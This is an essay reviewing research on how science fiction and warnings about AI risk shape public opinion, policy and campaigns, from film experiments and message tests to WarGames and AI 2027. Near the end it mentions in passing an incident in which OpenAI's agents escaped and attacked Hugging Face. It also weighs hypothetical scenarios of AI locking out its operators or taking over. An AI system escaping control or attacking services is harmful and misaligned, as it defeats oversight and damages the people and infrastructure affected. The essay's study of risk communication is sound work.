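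This result bears on Vicsek and Pinter's suggestion that people may dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. People who saw Skynet beside the warning were the least favourable to AI of all 16 groups. If mentioning a film made the warning sound silly, they should have been more favourable than people who read the warning alone. The test isn't exact, because someone can oppose AI without taking extinction seriously. It also doesn't show how a reference to *WALL-E* would affect a warning about depending on machines.

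### A whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a complete film and questioned them again about two weeks later. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the service robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. It has no robots, but it is about as long as *Robot and Frank* and had the same IMDb rating, and the students found the two films equally absorbing.

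Those who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what service robots do, by a full point on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was still 0.97 points after an average of 16 days. But one of the statements they rated was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". The film shows a robot doing chores for an old man, so much of the effect may come from remembering the plot.

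The film made little difference to whether students would use such a robot. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher than the other group's immediately afterwards and 0.12 points higher at the second measurement, but chance could easily explain both differences. The sample was too small to rule out an effect. The margin of error for the first result runs from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds, and an experiment of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 SD or larger.

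Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of robots, those with a clearer idea felt that robots suited them better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers randomly assigned only the films, so a student's general liking for technology could explain the connections between the later steps. The last two steps also overlap. Students answered one question about whether they were reluctant to imagine robots supporting elderly people and another about whether they could imagine using one themselves when they were old, so their answers were likely to match.

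*Robot and Frank* begins much like a delegation story, with a machine taking over the housework, but Frank keeps making his own decisions and recruits the robot for burglaries. The experiment is therefore about a friendly robot, not losing control. Still, it comes closer than any other experiment here to measuring willingness to delegate after a story. Appel and colleagues accept that a film about a dangerous technology might have a more negative effect. A student who had just watched "With Folded Hands" would presumably also have a clearer idea of household robots, but might want one much less.

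### Warnings without a story

The remaining experiments used non-fiction, mostly about the dangers of AI. Some gave people whole articles, with mixed results. In one, people read mock news articles about either the benefits or the risks of AI, and which one they read strongly influenced their beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. In another, with students at an American university, emphasizing either the benefits or the risks had no clear effect on opinions. The only effect was that an article covering both made students feel more positive.

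Critics of warnings about extinction often say these warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 people each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

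Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, each with a few opening lines, or to a control group that read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The last column adjusts for the number of tests, because about three of the 69 hypotheses they registered in advance would have looked significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

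| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
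| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Reading about catastrophe slightly raised people's estimates of how capable AI is of causing one. If it had also distracted them from AI's present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points in the second experiment, and the drop didn't recur in the larger third experiment. This is good evidence against a large distraction but weaker evidence against a small one, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

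The capability question was also ambiguous, because people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who had just read about AI escaping human control might consider a catastrophe possible without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question mixed several ideas, so from the second experiment on they also asked separately about likelihood and impact.

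The experiments tested individual readers straight after reading, but critics are also concerned about the effect on institutions. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring at the same time, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a parliament can debate only so many bills. Warnings could therefore push other problems out of the news and off the parliamentary agenda even if no reader's concern changed.

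In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks. This is true of how likely participants thought the harms were, but they rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, so they took catastrophe seriously without expecting it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was also the weakest theme in a test of campaign messages.

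Delegation stories span both categories. Lalami's heroine in *The Dream Hotel*, detained because of a prediction, suffers something close to a present harm, whereas in "The Machine Stops" a whole civilisation collapses. A story that led from the first situation to the second might make the catastrophe seem more likely, since it would begin with something readers already expect, but no one has tested this.

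### An earlier date

If people discount a danger because it seems distant, telling them it will come sooner should worry them more. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to teachers. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A fourth group was given no date.

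The dates hardly affected when people expected to lose their jobs and didn't meaningfully change support for retraining or a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, concern about unemployment was modestly higher. The university gives an inconsistent account of the separate dates. It first reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, but later states that only the latest date, 2060, significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable.

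That explanation may be unnecessary, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups hardly differ. With about 610 people in each group, an effect has to exceed roughly 0.11 SD to count as significant. If, to use invented figures, the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 SD and the 2026 text raised it by 0.09 SD, only the first effect would be significant, but chance could easily explain the 0.04 SD difference. To show that a distant date worries people more, researchers would have to directly compare the groups that read different dates.

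Menon and Zhang conclude that making a technological threat more immediate may not increase support for government action, but their experiment tested this only by changing a date in a short text. Knowing that something may happen in 2026 is different from imagining how it would affect one's own week, which is what made risks feel close to participants in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues. Menon and Zhang's texts were also about losing work, as in *Player Piano* or *Manna*, not about losing the ability to correct a machine.

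Still, in several experiments, warnings changed how worried people were more easily than they changed what people wanted done about AI. The warnings that Hou and colleagues used also worsened readers' view of AI's effect on society without clearly changing whom they held responsible for harm.

### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported shift followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent,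 severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

People had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so these figures aren't forecasts of what will happen. The 20-point rise in the median also exaggerates how much people changed their minds. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median of the 89 answers is the 45th in order of size. If the number of people choosing a range above 60% had risen only from 44 to 45, the median would still have jumped from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

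People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed more.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had known nothing about the subject. The result for experts comes from only two people who lowered their estimates. The pattern fits the evidence from science funding and satellites, where people changed their views more on the less familiar subject. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had learned a lot that evening might have decided that they had known little before it.

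The answers fit a general rise thousands of times better than an even mix of rises and falls, but the event had no control group, so the researchers can't tell which part of the evening caused the rise. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, although they answered anonymously. Of about 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first questionnaire and 113 the second, but the researchers could match both sets of answers for only 89. Forty people answered only the first, and if many of them left unconvinced, the reported rise is too high. Nobody measured whether the change lasted.

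The audience was also unusual. It had come to hear about a book with an alarming title, and its initial estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for a rise. Afterwards, 96% agreed. The survey evaluated a talk by Soares, who is one of the paper's two authors.

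The event shows that an hour of argument and discussion can accompany larger changes than a few sentences do, at least among interested newcomers. Comparing it with *Robot and Frank*, which the students also watched in one sitting, can't show whether a talk or a film is more persuasive, because the students and the Harvard audience were different people answering different questions.

### The missing comparison

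A limited search found no experiment that compares a delegation story with a revolt story or a factual text, though one may exist. In one of two experiments that came close, described by Appel and colleagues, Mara and Appel (2015) had people read either a short story or a factual leaflet about the same robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie. This comparison separates the effect of a story from the effect of its subject, but eeriness has little to do with losing control.

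*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. They read either a summary of existential risk from AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies; or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. The study can compare the effects of an argument and a scenario, but all four texts are non-fiction, and experts may react very differently from the public.

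In experiments with other kinds of fiction by Rapp and others, cited by Appel and colleagues, people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story had a fantastic setting than when it had a familiar one. Readers might therefore carry over more from a delegation story with a familiar setting, such as the hamburger restaurant in *Manna*, than from the battlefields of *Terminator*. But those experiments tested isolated pieces of information, and stories may not affect opinions in the same way.

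### An experiment that could answer the question

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to read one of five texts. Four would pair each of two subjects with each of two ways of presenting it, and the fifth would be an unrelated story.

| | Story | Factual text |
|---|---|---|
| People give up control by choice | Delegation story | Explanation of gradual loss of control |
| Machines take control by force | Revolt story | Explanation of a hostile takeover |

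The texts should otherwise be as alike as possible. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its water supply, and the taps run dry for a week. In the delegation story, the system obeys every instruction, but the town has dismissed its engineers and nobody else knows how to work the valves. In the revolt story, the engineers know what to do, but the system locks them out. The two stories could have the same characters, length and harm. The factual texts would explain the same two processes without characters or a plot.

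Researchers should write several such sets, about a hospital or a bank as well as a waterworks. With only one set, a single gripping scene might explain any difference between the stories' effects. Researchers should also measure how absorbed readers become, because a locked control room could be more exciting than an empty one.

The first outcome would be perceived risk. Readers would give separate ratings for how likely a gradual loss of control is, how likely a violent one is, and how bad each would be. This avoids the ambiguity in Hoes and Gilardi's first question. Readers would also say whether people could take a decision back after giving it to AI, which the polls didn't ask.

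Readers would assign blame for an incident that none of the texts mentions, with separate scores for the user, the company that built the system, the organisation that chose to use it, the regulator and the system itself. Separate scores could show that readers blamed all five more, which the rankings that Hou and colleagues used could not.

A test of people's willingness to delegate needs to give them a real choice, since they may say they distrust AI and then use it anyway. Readers could answer twenty questions for money and pass any of them to an AI system that they know is right 90% of the time. Halfway through, the researchers would offer a small extra payment to anyone who let the system answer all the remaining questions, with no chance to change their mind. Passing on a question would show ordinary reliance, while accepting the offer would show that someone will give up, for money,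 the right to take a decision back. The system must really be more accurate than most participants, because people would have good reason to refuse help from a less accurate one.

The researchers would repeat the measurements after at least two weeks. They could present the second questionnaire as a separate study and explain everything at the end, so that people would be less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Before anyone read anything, the researchers would ask how much each person knew about AI risk, a question Kestin and Soares asked too late. The researchers would also name their main outcome in advance, because three kinds of outcome and five groups allow dozens of comparisons.

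The number of participants depends on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. For two equal groups, the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*², or about 15.7 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number.

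| Difference to detect | People per group | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | about 175 | about 875 |
| 0.2 SD | about 390 | about 1,950 |
| 0.14 SD | about 800 | about 4,000 |
| 0.1 SD | about 1,570 | about 7,850 |

Rahmani and colleagues compared stories mostly with unrelated messages or no message, and found average effects of around 0.3 standard deviations (SD) on attitudes and beliefs. If a delegation story has an effect that large, 390 readers per group would be more than enough to compare it with an unrelated story. They would be too few to compare it with a factual text, because Oschatz and Marker found that stories outperformed other messages by only 0.14 SD. The difference in effect between a delegation story and a revolt story is unknown, so a careful researcher would plan for a difference of 0.1 SD.

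Testing whether telling a story helps *more* with one subject than with the other takes more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own margin of error. Detecting a gap of 0.2 SD between those differences takes about 785 people in each of the four main groups. Researchers must also recruit extra people because some won't answer the second questionnaire. If a quarter drop out, they must start with 520 people per group to finish with 390.

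Such an experiment could separate possibilities that surveys do not. If the delegation story and its factual counterpart raised concern about gradual loss of control equally, the effect would come from the subject rather than the plot. If the revolt story raised concern about both dangers, films like *Terminator* might prepare people for warnings about dependence instead of distracting them. A delegation story might also have an effect that an opinion poll would miss, by making people refuse the payment for giving up their remaining decisions without making them more worried about AI.

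## Do these stories influence policy and campaigns?

Researchers can't run experiments that control which films political leaders watch, so the evidence about policy comes from journalists, aides and the politicians themselves. Their accounts usually establish that a leader saw or read a story. Showing that the story changed a decision also requires a good idea of what the leader would have done otherwise.

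### Three leaders

*WarGames* (1983) is the best evidence that these stories have influence. The film begins with a surprise drill in which some missile officers fail to turn their launch keys, so the government gives their job to a computer. A teenager then breaks into the computer, thinking he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, describes how Ronald Reagan responded to *WarGames* after watching it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan recounted the plot to a group that included sixteen members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Memos, studies and working groups followed, and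 in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on computer security.

Every step in this sequence has a known date and a witness, which is rare. But the government already had people who knew the answer. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Air Force-funded think tank RAND, had warned that outsiders could break into networked computers. He also advised the film's writers. When they doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. *WarGames* therefore brought Ware's warning, by then sixteen years old, to a president who had not heard it. The film probably affected the timing of the government's response more than its specialists' beliefs.

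The effect didn't last, either. NSDD-145 made the National Security Agency responsible for securing computer networks throughout the United States. Members of Congress who cared about civil liberties objected to giving a spy agency that role, and the subject dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years. The Modern War Institute's summary of a talk by Kaplan goes straight from the film to the review and the directive, which makes the film look more decisive than it does in his book.

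Reagan could have meant the whole plot when he asked about "something like this", including the decision to replace the officers with a computer. Kaplan thinks he was asking about hacking, and Vessey evidently thought so too. The government's directive dealt with interception and unauthorised access, not with handing decisions to machines.

The evidence that fiction influenced Joe Biden is weaker. On 30 October 2023, he signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

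Reed's remark suggests that Biden was concerned about AI before he saw the film, and the rest of the report supports this. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, before the film reached cinemas, he met civil society advocates in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien link his wish to label anything AI produces to these fakes, not to the film. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's AI "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, but the article quotes the same remark by Reed, which doesn't support that claim. Biden would very likely have signed much the same order without seeing the film.

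In the third case, the politician reported his own reading. Douthat (2025) interviewed the American vice president in Rome for a *New York Times* podcast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. In the exchange about AI, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *AI #117*, Vance says he has read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't give a title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Six days earlier, Douthat (2025) had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) also names *AI 2027* as the work that Vance read.

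Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might continue and end up dominating everyone through its AI. *AI 2027* contains the same dilemma, but an American politician would think about China anyway. Vance disagreed with the scenario on other points. He expected fairly slow change and no mass unemployment, and he worried most about teenagers who find chatbots more satisfying than people.

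Vance's answer about a pause can be read as evidence for or against the influence of *AI 2027*. He didn't dismiss the idea, which thezvi found more encouraging than expected, but he also gave the standard argument against it. No source connects his reading of the scenario to a decision. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (September 2026) contrasted his unease about some uses of AI with his administration's support for deregulation. Even if *AI 2027* affected his opinions, they are not the same as the government's policy.

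All three cases also have a selection problem. Reagan often watched a film after dinner at Camp David, and people remember this one because a directive followed. A reporter has little reason to mention a president's choice of film when nothing came of it. A president alarmed by a Tom Cruise film also makes a better story than one alarmed by a briefing, so Bostrom's good-story bias can distort the history of policy as well as forecasts.

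### The campaign against killer robots

Campaigners work on an issue for years, which gives researchers plenty to observe. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates of a ban on fully autonomous weapons in depth and took part in key campaign events as an observer. Scholars of international relations had often claimed that popular culture affects world politics, but had rarely tested this by observing the people involved. Carpenter was interested in *constitutive* theories, which hold that stories help define what people see as a problem and what they can imagine doing about it. A story could have this influence without causing any particular decision.

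In her essays for general readers, Carpenter disputed the accusation that campaigners were reacting to films. Good Authority's *The Skynet factor* traces the campaigners' concern to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers who raised it in 2009. They were responding to real military robots that seemed likely to remove people from decisions about targets, and their mission statement doesn't mention science fiction.

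Opponents of a ban brought up films too. Carpenter describes a conference where one expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*, then promised to be objective rather than "demonizing" the weapons. The picture implied that the campaigners' fears came from films. Another expert accused the campaign of "hype". Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, thought the best reply was to mention science fiction first and then talk about the real world.

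The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made some use of fiction, most obviously in its name. Carpenter's article cites two 2014 pieces by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter thought the term "killer robots" affected press coverage but not public fear. She thought campaigners were channelling a fear the public already had.

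People accused of getting their ideas from Hollywood have a reason to deny it in interviews and to leave *Terminator* out of their mission statements. Observing them at events helps, but it can't show what they would have worried about if such films had never been made. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, also suggested that the influence might run from public attitudes to fiction. American films and television contain many kinds of armed robot, some of them sympathetic, so she wondered why the uprising had become the standard image. She suspected that it became popular because people were already uneasy about letting machines kill.

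The campaigners mainly object to letting a machine, rather than a person, make the decision to kill. They would reject a weapon that picks its own targets even if it never disobeyed. But the films that both sides mentioned are mostly about machines that rebel, so opponents can easily answer that no such machine exists.

### What campaigners do now

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she complains that early articles about the institute's work on AI risk always had a Terminator in them, and objects that real AI systems have no malice. The institute has sponsored a competition in which teams invent futures with friendly AI, and it helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts in which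 AI benefits people fairly. The first winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally until a rare murder disturbs them.

The institute has an interest in how people picture AI, since it also organised a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It presumably hopes that the public will take its warnings more seriously if they don't picture a Terminator-style robot. The contests show that writers can produce hopeful stories for a prize. *Scientific American* gives no evidence on whether the stories change anyone's mind or whether many people will see them.

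Other campaigners have tested messages directly. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three short messages on each of six themes and showed each person fifteen sets of four messages. From each set, people chose the messages that would most and least motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about human extinction and similar catastrophes did worst.

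This method gives only relative scores. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores about zero, however strongly they feel about it. If all eighteen messages became twice as moving, the scores would stay the same, and one theme would still come last. The result therefore can't support the paper's stronger claim that warnings of extinction fail to move the public. The abstract states that the extinction theme did worst in every demographic group, but the paper reports that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Respondents said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they acted.

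Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and his co-authors include a colleague there and a strategist at Blue State, a campaign agency. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but they plan to win support for audits, safety tests and liability rules by talking about present harms. They hope the same rules will later prevent catastrophes, though they admit that governments might adopt only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

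The plan has another problem. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. A novel about unemployment, such as *Player Piano*, could leave its readers thinking about retraining rather than politics.

Engagious, an American opinion research firm, tested a longer argument in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the message. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups, over two rounds. It recommends starting with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then describing a real incident, then future catastrophes, and finally the rules that could help.

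The incident was the summer's attack by OpenAI's escaped agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it. In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Engagious reports that the incident had a "sizable persuasive effect" in the second round. But Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

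| Part of the script | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect catastrophe | Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Effect on people | AI is making people dumber | AI is dehumanising |
| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | Admits that the danger sounds like Hollywood |

Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference, as could news about AI between the rounds. The firm's summary doesn't include the number of participants or name a client. It describes the test as a search for arguments in favour of safety rules. The opposing script, which promised medical miracles and patient tutors, did so badly that it may not have been the other side's best case.

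After hearing the second script, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and other science fiction. Engagious thinks the script's mention of Hollywood may have encouraged this. The script is close to what Garlasco advises, except that it paired the reference to fiction with a real example, which gave people a reason not to laugh. Participants still found the danger plausible, which is weak evidence against Vicsek and Pinter's suggestion that people dismiss risks that resemble films.

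Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, including compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to frighten people with stories of AI destroying civilisation before asking them to support such rules.

### Which stories should writers supply?

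Chubb and colleagues call for more realistic stories about AI in their paper on missing AI narratives and a possible "AI story crisis". Nina Beguš, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told Scientific American that fiction should "consider machines for what they are". A person who expects dangerous AI to look like a robot soldier may not recognise the danger in a program that ranks job applicants.

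Delegation stories such as *Manna* and *The Dream Hotel* can meet this demand for realism because they don't need a conscious or hostile machine. But not all delegation stories are realistic, as the humanoids' tamper-proof brain shows. Insisting strictly on realism would also largely rule out Forster's story, which looked absurdly remote from the technology of 1909.

Javorsky calls for hopeful stories, and argues that people can't steer towards a good future that they haven't imagined. Vicsek and Pinter also want hopeful stories, to narrow the imagination gap. There is also a more practical argument, that gloomy stories could make AI worse to deal with. Scientific American describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative drew hostile behaviour from it. One of the researchers, Pat Pataranutaporn, asks why science fiction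 can't give people hope. He later worked on the letters from 2050, which may have made a good climate future look less likely. That possibility is a reason to test hopeful stories before relying on them.

Hopeful stories about AI can also show people delegating a worrying amount to it. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's competition has a central AI that distributes goods fairly, and another has AI governance programs that argue for peace. Asimov's Machines do roughly the same in "The Evitable Conflict", and Byerley is horrified when he learns what that involves. A fair distribution of goods is worth wanting, but a hopeful story would be more useful if it also showed how people kept the power to change the arrangement. Banks at least lets people leave the Culture, and other stories could show characters training engineers to run the waterworks by hand or voting every few years on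 whether to keep the system.

Some writers want fiction to warn people. The AI Futures Project, which gave such a warning in *AI 2027*, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios. It proposed slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that scenarios like *AI 2027* move the public, because people underestimate rapid growth and have no experience of an AI takeover. They accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect opinion, but say this was because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

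If that explanation is right, stories about delegation should be more persuasive than extinction scenarios, because their early steps are familiar. But familiarity may not be enough. Engagious found that "AI is making people dumber" persuaded few participants, because those who used AI didn't think it was happening to them. Participants did worry about what AI was doing to children, so a writer might persuade more people with Underhill's daughter, who gives up the violin, than with an adult who can no longer read a map.

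Campaigners who want to warn about gradual loss of control also lack an incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The closest equivalent may be the apparent loss of skill at the four Polish clinics. Anyone who has waited for a test result can see why that matters, even though it involves no villain and no escape.
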